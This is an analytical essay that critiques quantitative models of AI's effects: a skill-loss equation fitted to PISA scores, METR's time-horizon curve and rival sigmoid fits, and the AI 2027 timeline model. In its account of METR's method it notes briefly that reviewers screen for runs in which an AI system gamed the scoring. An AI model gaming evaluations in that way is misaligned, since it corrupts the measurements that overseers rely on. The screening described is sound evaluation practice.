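More interestingly, the skill equation scored clearly better than rival models on BIC, which penalises extra parameters. Park and colleagues counted three parameters for it: α, β and a factor that converts H into PISA points. Fitting a separate straight line for each country took 30 parameters, and exponential decay with one shared rate and a starting level for each country took 16.

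The skill equation gives only a rate of change, so it also needs starting levels to produce scores. The fitted rates could have raised a country's score by at most about 50 points in 19 years. If all 15 countries had started at the same level, Indonesia, which had the least internet, would have come out near the top, but it is one of the lowest scorers in the panel. The model could not have reached an R² of 0.946 that way, so each country must have had its own starting level, and the natural source is its first PISA score. A starting level taken from the data doesn't count as a fitted parameter, but the model has still used 15 pieces of information about the scores it "predicts".

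| Model | Parameters counted | R² | Typical error (points) | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill equation | 3 | 0.946 | 12.0 | 521 |
| Straight line for each country | 30 | 0.981 | 7.2 | 541 |
| Exponential decay, one shared rate | 16 | 0.961 | 10.2 | 547 |
| Skill equation, starting levels counted | 18 | 0.946 | 12.0 | 590 |

With 102 points, BIC adds a penalty of ln 102, or 4.62, for each parameter. The 15 starting levels therefore add about 69, which moves the skill equation from first place to last.

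The figure of 590 is somewhat unfair to the skill equation, because its error would have been smaller if the modellers had fitted its starting levels freely, as they did for the exponential model. To bring the figure back to 541, though, the error would have to shrink from 12.0 to about 9.4 points, which is lower than the exponential model's error with freely fitted starting levels. Alternatively, the exponential model could start from each country's first score and be penalized only for its decay rate. It would then beat 521 as long as its typical error stayed below 12.6 points. Neither calculation proves that the skill equation is worse, but its published lead of 20 units comes from penalizing only the exponential model for its starting levels.

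The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the OECD average. Park and colleagues gave every model two parameters, and the skill equation had the best AIC, by 1.7 units over logistic decay and by more than 4 over a straight line. But a straight line uses one of its parameters for its starting level, while the skill equation uses both for rates. The skill equation also takes the whole adoption curve as an input, which the other models do not. Adding AIC's 2-unit penalty for a parameter to account for the skill equation's starting level would eliminate its lead over logistic decay.

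### Averages over pupils and countries

A model with only three parameters can overfit when those parameters absorb the effects of everything mixed together in the averages. This differs from the usual sense of overfitting, in which a model has so many parameters that it fits the noise.

The first difficulty is averaging over pupils, because the learning term is not linear in capability. If half the pupils have a capability of 0.9 and half 0.3, the average is 0.6. Ignoring ε, the factor H(1 − H) is 0.09 for the strong group and 0.21 for the weak one, an average of 0.15. Calculated from the average capability, the factor is 0.24, which is 60 percent too high. A fit to averages would compensate with a lower α, which would be wrong for both groups. Averaging also affected Park and colleagues' own results. The two equations predicted 46 to 152 percent more capability loss than a simulation of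 separate individuals, because some people in the simulation delegated little and stayed skilled.

PISA also tests a new group of fifteen-year-olds each time, whereas β in the equation is the rate at which someone who once had a skill loses it through disuse. Scores could fall between 2003 and 2022 without any pupil forgetting anything, if the later group had learned less in the first place or if more pupils from poor families had stayed in school long enough to sit the test. The fit uses the share of people with internet access for D, which the model defines as the share of tasks a person hands over, even though people with internet access may still do tasks such as arithmetic themselves.

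Internet adoption rose steadily almost everywhere over these years, so it correlates with anything else that did. Park and colleagues answer the objection that other causes may explain the decline by arguing that scores had already fallen to 489 by 2018, that countries with more internet declined more steeply, and that a rival cause would have to track internet adoption across 15 countries on three continents. Income would track it, because the countries that went online early were mostly rich. They also started with high scores, which left them more room to fall, while Indonesia and Turkey started low and gained slightly. Countries that score high in any one round also tend to have had some luck, so their scores tend to slip a little afterwards.

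To isolate the effect of the internet, researchers need variation in access that does not depend on how rich or how keen on technology a place was. *3G Internet and PISA* notes that access depends on family and country circumstances, so it uses differences in when and where 3G mobile networks arrived between 2000 and 2018, along with the scores of more than 2.5 million pupils in 82 countries. The design is still observational, but it rules out many of the confounders that remain in a comparison of 15 national averages.

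The results of PISA 2025, published in September 2026, came too late for the fit and so provide a small out-of-sample test. With adoption at 90 percent, the fitted equation implies a fall of about four points in the OECD average over three years. Scores did fall, but a straight line and an exponential also predict a fall, so the result does little to separate the models. It also doesn't settle the cause. Downes (2026), in *PISA 2025*, noted with some surprise that the OECD's announcement mentioned socio-economic factors, digital distraction and AI use but not Covid. Teachers' unions also blame a shortage of teachers (Education International, *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage*, 2026).

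The PISA decline of 5.6 percent was smaller than the skill-loss model predicted. Park and colleagues conclude that calculator-like tools must lie in the model's safe region, and they count this as a validating prediction. If both a larger and a smaller fall support the model, the scores are no longer a test of it.

### Four forgetting rates from four observations

Outside the schools, the four forgetting rates each come from a single study. Each rate is −ln(1 − decline) divided by the length of exposure. This gives 0.047 per session for the trial with GPT-4, 0.02 per week for doctors whose detection of polyps fell by 21 percent after 12 weeks of AI-assisted colonoscopy, 0.01 per month for people who navigated by GPS for three years, and 0.002 per month for airline pilots.

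Park and colleagues inferred two of these declines rather than taking them from direct measurements of lost skill. The GPS study reported a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory, which they took to be consistent with a decline of roughly 30 percent. For the pilots, they treated a 38 percent failure rate on a simulator test of awareness as a 38 percent loss in the average pilot's skill. Their defense is that nearly all the pilots had once mastered the tasks. But a failure rate can differ from the average loss, since a pilot can fail narrowly without having lost all skill, or pass after losing a good deal.

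The paper also states that the rates span a factor of about 25, from 0.002 to 0.047, and attributes this to real differences between skills. The ratio is meaningless because the pilots' rate of 0.002 is per month and the students' rate of 0.047 is per session. On a monthly scale, the polyp rate is about 0.087, some 43 times the pilots' rate. The students' rate cannot be converted to a monthly rate without knowing how often sessions take place.

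The fit used one free constant for each of the four declines, so almost any falling curve would have matched them. The studies do support the more modest claim that people who rely heavily on a tool often do worse without it.

### Where the 0.85 comes from

In the equations, full skill stops being a stable state at K = 1. The 0.85 threshold comes from a simulation of 100 artificial people over 200 time steps. At each step, a person delegates with probability D, gains or loses a little skill with some random noise, and adjusts D based on the AI's capability and what the others are doing. Park and colleagues ran the simulation 50 times for each of 50 values of K between 0.50 and 0.99. Average final skill stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, then dropped to 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. They define the threshold as the value of K where average final skill falls most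 steeply.

The paper attributes the gap between 0.85 and 1 to noise, which pushes some people over the boundary before the equations alone would. The starting point matters at least as much. The simulated people begin with H near 0.8 and D near 0.1. If we solve the two equations from exactly that point, with the supplement's baseline rates and no noise, skill recovers fully when K is 0.70 and falls almost to zero when K is 0.78. According to the supplement, skill stays near 1 for all K below 1 if the start is H = 0.95 and D = 0.02. The critical K therefore depends partly on how skilled people were and how much they already delegated when the simulation began, and no data set supplied either value.

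The equations also tip at a lower K than the simulation, so something outside them must help the simulated people keep their skills. One candidate is the 5 percent chance at every step that the AI fails and everyone has to work unaided. Another is the assumed scope of AI, which Park and colleagues say shifts the threshold. Neither the equations nor the supplement's step-by-step account of the simulation includes scope, so a critic could not recompute its effect from the paper alone.

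The forgetting and learning rates in the simulation are also assumptions. Because the unit of time is arbitrary, the useful comparison is the ratio of β to α, which is 0.6 in the simulation and about 0.3 in the PISA fit. Slower forgetting raises the threshold. Varying one parameter at a time gave thresholds from about 0.82 to 0.92, which Park and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. They acknowledge in the supplement that this exercise used different baseline values from the main analysis. It gave thresholds between 0.875 and 0.905 for γ between 0.01 and 0.50, whereas the main analysis gave 0.855 with γ at 0.50.

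To use the threshold as a trigger, a regulator must measure K. Park and colleagues divide an AI system's score on a test by the score of human experts, cap the ratio at 1 and average over four tests: academic multiple-choice questions, short programming problems, the US medical licensing exam and the US bar exam. GPT-4, released in March 2023, gets 0.96, 0.67, 1.00 and 0.83, an average of 0.86, just above the threshold. A later re-evaluation found a much lower bar exam score, which reduces the average to 0.83, just below the threshold. The choice of tests has a larger effect. Dropping the programming problems would raise the original average to 0.93, and dropping the medical exam instead would lower it to 0.82.

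Later systems score between 0.94 and 0.96, above the threshold whichever figure is used for the bar exam. If the index and the threshold are both right, the skill loss was triggered by 2024 at the latest, and human skill in the simulation eventually falls to around 5 percent. But a time step has no stated length in days or years, so nobody can say when the loss should have become visible, or whether its absence so far counts against the model.

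### How long recovery takes

The paper's most alarming claim is that the loss is practically irreversible, that removing the AI would not restore the skill, and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. In the supplement's supporting calculation, with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, going from no skill to half skill without any AI takes about 2,000 time units.

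The first equation can be solved exactly in this case. With D = 0 it becomes dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H), and the time needed to rise from H₁ to H₂ is

t = ln[ (H₂ + ε)(1 − H₁) / ((H₁ + ε)(1 − H₂)) ] / (α(1 + ε))

For H₁ = 0 and H₂ = 0.5 the logarithm is ln 102, or 4.62, and dividing by 0.0505 gives 92 time units. The 2,000 equals 1/(αε), the time recovery from zero to full skill would take if it continued at its initial rate, but in this model people learn faster as they regain skill. The main text of the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same ε, which the formula closely reproduces for a start at H = 0.01. The main text is therefore correct, and the 2,000 elsewhere in the paper is more than twenty times as large.

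Recovery is not slow compared with the loss, either. Suppose people start at a skill of 0.8 and delegate everything for 100 time units. With β = 0.03, their skill falls to 0.04. If they then stop using AI, they return to 0.8 in about 86 units. A society that has also lost its teachers and manuals might have a much smaller ε, as Park and colleagues suggest, but recovery time depends only logarithmically on ε. Making ε ten times smaller raises the 92 units to about 138.

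The equations do contain a trap that lasts as long as the AI is available. Unskilled people keep delegating because the AI is better than they are, and since complete dependence is stable for every K, a somewhat weaker AI would not lead them to stop. This raises the question of how a society would ever choose to stop delegating, but it gives no reason to believe that the skill could not return if it did.

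### The 20 percent rule and the authors' own caveat

The 92 percent is the relative increase from 0.159 to 0.305, two low numbers from the same simulation. The simulated people started at about 0.8, so the rule reduces their loss from 0.64 to 0.50, or by a little under a quarter. Park and colleagues set 0.5 as the threshold for a resilient population, and of the rules they tried, only 40 percent unaided work passes it. On their index, AI systems from 2024 onwards score 0.94 or more. Simulated losses are larger at those scores, but they report the rule's effect only for 0.9.

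The paper also addresses a serious objection, that people who hand one task to AI can spend the time getting better at another. In a version of the model with two skills, total capability rises modestly if people put all the time they save on the first skill into the second. The gain disappears once AI becomes good at both. This is a sensible way to set out the disagreement, which then depends on how many skills AI becomes good at and how fast. But the argument rests on equations alone, with no data on how people use the time they save.

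Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis but say that current evidence does support the decay rates. They are right about the threshold, but they probably overstate the evidence for the decay rates, given where the four numbers come from. Their caveat is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because a threshold that is still a hypothesis can't support the policy uses they suggest for it. In the abstract, they write that the findings provide "quantitative foundations for AI capability-threshold governance", and in the discussion they ask how capable AI should be allowed to become in a given field before practice becomes mandatory.

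The weaker claim, that some unaided practice preserves skill, still holds. The US Federal Aviation Administration already recommends, without relying on a critical K, that pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low.

The model also makes two predictions that simpler models do not, and its defenders could fairly call this its main use. Skill should drop suddenly as AI improves, and recovering it after the AI is withdrawn should be much harder than if the decline simply reversed. Researchers could test the second prediction with a few hundred people and enough time. Because Park and colleagues published their equations, readers can also solve them and find that the figure of 2,000 should be 92.

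### How three other models describe their results

Other small models from 2026 also have thresholds in the relation between people and AI, and their authors make claims of varying strength about them.

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, make claims about policy almost as strong as those about skill loss. In their model, people pick up errors from one another and from AI systems, which then retrain on what people say. Each period, the average human error becomes (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α times its previous value plus (1 − δ)μ times the AI's error, where δ here is the share of errors that checking removes, μ the share of information that comes from AI, and α the degree to which social networks amplify errors. The AI's error drifts towards the human average. Without regulation, these two equations imply that errors die out only when (1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α + μ] is less than 1. With δ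 = 0.1 and μ = 0.3, the expression is 0.96 for α = 1.1 and 1.03 for α = 1.2, so a small change in amplification can determine whether errors die out or grow without limit.

The expression can exceed 1 only if α does. So whether society needs the filtering of AI content that Bos and Bosi recommend depends on how strongly real networks amplify errors, and their derivation requires no measured value for that. They still describe a "sharp regulatory frontier" with direct policy relevance and say it gives a formal foundation to the approach of laws such as the EU's AI Act. They acknowledge that the equation is a first-order approximation for beliefs close to the truth. Beyond the frontier, beliefs move far from the truth, and the approximation stops being reliable.

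The model of trust in government AI by Lai and colleagues has much the same mathematical form, but they handle this limit differently. In the cases they simulate, the system fails to recover once the strength with which scandals feed one another plus the persistence of memory reaches about 1. With a strength of 0.4 and a persistence of 0.5, every shock fades, but raising the strength to a little over 0.5 makes shocks grow. They point out that the model's trust values already fall outside their meaningful range just below that threshold, so readers should rely on its stability results only at some distance from it. They present their results only as implications of the model, and they warn that a quick return to calm may just mean that people with a legitimate grievance gave up.

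*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work in subject to the skill-loss model. Its equations track two kinds of human intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems and the knowledge built up through experience, along with machine capability, which changes faster. AI can strengthen or weaken either kind of intelligence. Depending on the parameters, the stable state can vanish, as it does in the skill-loss model, or give way to lasting oscillations. Jolakoski and colleagues call the model phenomenological, meaning that its equations describe possible behaviour without deriving it from known mechanisms in the brain.

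Jolakoski and colleagues are also stricter about the evidence. One study they discuss, which Park and colleagues also cite, followed 54 adults who wrote essays in three sessions over four months. Those who used a language model remembered less of what they had just written, and recordings showed weaker brain connectivity during the task. Only 18 returned for a further session in which they switched conditions. Jolakoski and colleagues conclude that such results concern what people do during a task and do not establish lasting damage, and that irreversible decline caused by AI "remains a modeling hypothesis".

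## The AI time-horizon curve: one data series, several rival curves

The models of skill loss and public trust rest on few measurements, and better ones may take years. METR's time-horizon curve gains points every few months as new AI systems come out, so new data can quickly show that an equation for it is wrong. The curve comes from two fits. The first converts each system's successes and failures into a time horizon in minutes, and the second draws a line through those horizons against the systems' release dates. Most of the public dispute is about the line, but the reliability of the points matters just as much.

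### From timed tasks to a doubling time

The points METR published in the first half of 2026 come from 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of experience to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a task usually gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

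The AI system then gets the same instructions and a set of software tools, and METR runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the system gamed the scoring. The time the AI takes doesn't count, so a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI can work alone. METR warns that its human timings probably exceed what a professional who already knew the project would need.

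For each system, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects how capable the system is, and β is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when the right-hand side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) collects figures from METR's report on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The model had a 50 percent horizon of 137 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.57, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40 percent. The same curve gives GPT-5 an 86 percent chance on a 15-minute task and a 26 percent chance on an eight-hour one. Requiring 80 percent reliability instead of 50 divides the horizon by 5.5, equivalent to going back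 321 days at the 131-day doubling time.

A 50 percent chance of success is also an average over tasks, and a model's success rate can vary widely between them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In the last step, METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, ln h = a + bd. The doubling time is ln 2 / b. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not force the points onto a line. They still fall close to one, with an R² of 0.98 in METR's original study.

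### A sigmoid that fitted twelve times better

METR's trend is an exponential, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic plot. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, or logistic S-curve, to the 15 systems METR had marked as the frontier between 2019 and November 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The sigmoid's midpoint, where its growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, before the paper was published.

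The errors are in squared minutes, so the typical miss was about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential. Scoring this way gives the most recent systems nearly all the influence. Suppose a curve puts one system at 2 minutes when METR measured 4, and another at 140 minutes when METR measured 160. The errors are 4 and 400 in squared minutes but 1 and 0.19 in doublings, which makes the first miss the larger one.

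A curve whose errors are measured in minutes can therefore put all the early systems near zero with almost no penalty. A sigmoid that has its inflection point on 6 June 2025 and closely fits that year's systems gives GPT-4, from March 2023, a horizon of well under a minute, while METR's estimate is about four minutes. That error is negligible in minutes, but on a log scale it is more than two doublings.

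The right scale depends on the measurement errors, which for time horizons grow roughly in proportion to the horizon. GPT-4's four-minute estimate is very unlikely to be off by an hour, while the interval for a system at 12 hours spans tens of hours. A log scale is therefore closer to correct for this series, and the exponential fits much better on that scale.

The comparison was also uneven because METR had fitted its exponential to log minutes. An exponential fitted directly to minutes would have scored better than 340, though perhaps not better than 27. At face value, the sigmoid leads by 38 units of AIC on 15 points, before a penalty of 2 for its additional parameter. But AIC is valid only if both curves were fitted to the same measure of error and that measure describes the noise correctly. Ge and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair. They consider continued exponential growth plausible,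 and wrote the paper to show how fragile the forecasts are.

METR rejects the logistic curve for a different reason. The data show no slowing, so they can't determine the curve's ceiling, as in the early part of any S-curve. When METR fitted a sigmoid, the inflection fell far in the future. Ge and colleagues, who had several more months of data and measured errors in minutes, placed it in the past.

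### What happened to the ceiling

Both curves described past data, so only results from later systems could distinguish them. Ge and colleagues give no number for their sigmoid's ceiling, but it must be twice the curve's height at the inflection point in early June 2025. METR had estimated a time horizon of 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The curve must therefore have been near 100 minutes at the inflection point, so it levels off between three and four hours.

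| System | METR result published | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | |

Opus 4.5 had already passed the ceiling when the paper came out in February 2026. For Mythos Preview, even the low end of the interval is more than twice the ceiling. METR changed its task set over this period, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable, but no plausible adjustment would bring the later systems under four hours.

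Ge and colleagues also had a more interesting model, though its central idea has held up better than its forecast. It treats capability as the product of two sigmoids, one for the basic language model and one for "reasoning", which means training a model to work through a problem in steps before answering. They proved that a product of staggered sigmoids keeps growing quickly until the last one passes its inflection. On this view, progress looks exponential as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving. The fitted version put the inflection for reasoning in June 2026 and stayed close to METR's original trend, which doubles every seven months, until about July. Starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes, that trend would have reached only about seven hours by then, and Mythos Preview had already passed that.

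People who extended the exponential also guessed too low. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile. She had taken the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised it to account for recent acceleration. She withdrew the forecast in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. By November the best systems had reached about 40 hours, her 80th percentile, with more than a month of the year left.

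### The end of the measurable range

The later points in the table are also the least certain. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and the longest takes about 30 hours. If a system succeeds on most of the long tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate falls to 50%. The estimate then depends on the slope of the logistic curve, which is determined mostly by shorter tasks.

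Technical choices that once made little difference therefore begin to matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Correcting it lowered the estimated horizons of recent systems by up to 20 percent and of earlier ones by less. METR's David Rein wrote of the Opus 4.6 result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," as quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI.

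The interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, spans 2.7 doublings, or almost a year of progress at 131 days per doubling. A trigger set at 20 hours could therefore have been crossed months earlier or still be months away.

METR has since updated its task suite, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 110 days.

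The new suite also has a weakness, because most of its human times are estimates. If experts overstate every task's length by the same proportion, the line on a logarithmic plot shifts up but keeps its slope, so the doubling time doesn't change. If they overstate long tasks more than short ones, the line becomes steeper. For example, if the ratio of estimated to true time grew by 10 percent with each doubling of true length, a horizon that doubled every 131 days would appear to double every 115.

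### What better statistics change

METR's logistic fit assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, drops that assumption and uses data from 26 systems to estimate one flexible curve, shared by all of them, for how difficulty rises with human time. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps and look identical on METR's plot.

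Nguyen and Fithian tested this by cross-validation, leaving out a fifth of the 79 families of related tasks at a time. On average, their two new models did better than METR's method on all twelve scores. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates for these systems fall outside METR's 95 percent intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new methods give nearly the same estimates.

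The test covers new tasks but the same AI systems, so it provides no evidence about future systems. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. Their result mostly changes how we should interpret the horizons from 2023 and 2024, when leading systems were crossing the flat stretch and their horizons could jump without much gain in ability.

They also found that repeated runs give less information than METR's model assumes. If runs were independent, a system would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60 percent of the tasks it attempted. The actual figure was 83 percent, so six runs on one task count as far fewer than six independent observations.

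Nguyen and Fithian also gave each system an ability score that doesn't use human task times. After rescaling, this score matched METR's estimates almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. Progress can therefore be correctly described as a steady rise in ability or a steady doubling of time horizons, and the exponential appears when ability is converted into human time. Whether that conversion will stay the same for tasks of a week or a month is unknown, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume it will. Another flat stretch at those lengths would make horizons jump again, and a steep one would slow their growth, even if the systems kept improving at the same rate.

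A second reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact even when they come from a few attempts or a guess. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. An error in the human times as large as the usual gap between one person and another would shift the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about five months at 131 days per doubling.

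ErnestScribbler couldn't test one remaining possible bias without more data from METR. If stronger engineers tend to get the harder tasks, the measured times for long tasks are shorter than an ordinary engineer would need, and the true trend is somewhat faster than the measured one.

### Which systems and which years

An analyst also has to decide which systems to include. Ge and colleagues used 15 of the 28 that METR had tested. Keeping only the record-holders makes sense for measuring how good the best AI is, but a system is more likely to set a record if measurement error inflated its estimated time horizon. When the errors are all about the same size, this raises the whole line without changing its slope. However, the errors grew as the suite ran out of hard tasks, so the latest records are probably the most overestimated, which makes the line a little too steep.

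The choice of years matters more. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the whole history, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The newest figure is about 110 days. An analyst who used only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months apart, would get 60 days.

Extending each of these from the same starting point, 12 hours in February 2026, to the beginning of 2030 gives very different results, even though every row assumes an exponential:

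| Period used | Doubling time | Horizon in January 2030 | In working years of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history to 2025 | 210 days | 1,300 hours | 0.7 |
| 2024 | 185 days | 2,500 hours | 1.3 |
| 2025 | 135 days | 18,000 hours | 9 |
| Latest, November 2026 | 110 days | 99,000 hours | 50 |

The first row describes a system that can do a job of several months, and the last describes one that can do more than a whole career's work as a single project. A budget or law based on one row could make no sense under another. The rows also don't cover every reasonable curve. The doubling time has shortened with each newer period, which could mean that the trend changed once, around 2024, and growth has been steadily exponential since. It could also mean that growth is superexponential, with the percentage rate itself rising, in which case even the last row is too low. If a slowdown begins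 next year, all four rows are too high, and the existing data can't rule that out either.

### The curve in public argument

The time-horizon chart has had an unusually large influence on how people think about AI. Nguyen and Fithian credit it with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. The *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the long-running doubling in the number of transistors on a chip. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared it to the Keeling Curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the air that shaped climate policy. Steinhardt's comparison makes the time horizon seem somewhat more objective than it is, because instruments measure carbon dioxide directly, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on the chosen tasks.

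Forecasters depend on the METR graph too. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project described it as the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The article also cites a Google DeepMind engineer who called the graph many people's first introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal.

Readers have sometimes concluded more from a single point than it could support. After the Opus 4.6 result, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that the trend was speeding up. It probably was, but that result didn't establish it. At the older 196-day doubling time, the time horizon would have grown from Opus 4.5's five hours to about 6.5 hours by the release of Opus 4.6. That is inside the newer model's interval.

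Some conclusions hold under every reasonable treatment of the data. Time horizons have grown from four minutes for GPT-4 to a working week, a factor of about 600, or nine doublings in three and a half years. Even if the true horizons were 2.3 times longer or shorter, the growth would still be very large. No analysis of the long-run trend gives a doubling time much above seven months, and the newest results show no slowing. A government can safely assume that AI is improving quickly on tasks of this kind, and that rules written around what the best systems can do today will soon be out of date. It can't use the curve to predict the month in which a system will reach a given horizon, the ceiling, if there is one, or the horizon in 2030.

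All of this applies only to "tasks of this kind." METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared the curve with data OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He found that, at 80 percent reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Faisal gives the companies' adjusted figures as 16 minutes and 9 minutes, respectively.

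The ratios are rough because Naam had to convert scores from another index into METR's units, and because staff may hand over messier tasks than METR would include. But OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on those in METR's original suite. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the doubling time won't apply to real work any better than the horizon does.

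METR's new suite includes some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came closest on the first task, reaching what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say how fast models are improving at them.

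## The AI Futures Model and a simpler rival

A forecaster who uses METR's time-horizon curve to predict when AI will take over AI research must also assume how long a horizon would be enough and how much AI will speed up the research along the way. The AI Futures Project has built its forecasts by adding such assumptions to the curve.

Its best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a month-by-month story of AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A timeline model, mainly by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, supported the story by forecasting the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

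### A curve that reaches infinity

The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolates METR's time horizons at 80 percent reliability until they are long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland set that length at ten years of human work and Jurkovic at a month and a half. Each gave roughly 40 percent probability to exponential growth and 40 percent to superexponential growth, in which every doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

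In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, turned that description into an equation:

H(t) = H₀ (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

H₀ is the starting horizon (15 minutes), T₀ is the first doubling time (4.5 months), and α is the fraction by which each doubling time is shorter than the last (0.1). The doubling times add up to T₀/α, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028 whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most common arrival date was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

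The result therefore depends heavily on α, which the forecasters fixed at 10 percent with no uncertainty. At 5 percent the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, and at 15 percent after 30. They argued that someone who can do a one-week task needs few extra skills to do a one-year task. That is a reason to expect some acceleration, but not to choose this particular equation or value of α. titotal doubted even the general claim, since AI systems have far more worked examples of short tasks to learn from.

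The model also assumed, for every curve, that AI speeds up research as it improves, so even the "exponential" version was superexponential. When titotal ran the speed-up equation backwards, the equation implied that progress was already 66 percent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's effect was 3 to 30 percent.

### The write-up, the code and the graph

The forecasters preferred their other method, which began with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. They fitted a logistic curve to past scores to estimate when AI would match the best humans, assuming a ceiling well above human performance. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve had already nearly levelled off, which is a common result of fitting S-curves to early data.

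This made little difference to the forecast, because the code never used the curve. It used date ranges that the forecasters had entered themselves. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while the curve gave early 2026 to early 2027. Lifland said the curve had informed his estimate, which is a reasonable way to forecast, but readers of the write-up could easily have thought the data had produced the dates.

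A graph that members of the group had shared as the scenario's prediction did not come from the model either. According to its caption, each doubling got 15 percent easier, but the simulations used 10 percent. New AI systems that fell on the graph's line were therefore not evidence for the model.

### Six stories for the same points

titotal then fitted two superexponential equations, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. They fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. To show how much freedom the data left, titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and endorsed none of them.

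| Story | Horizon reaches 1.5 months | Horizon reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20 percent less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential with research speed-up | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Faster exponential of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

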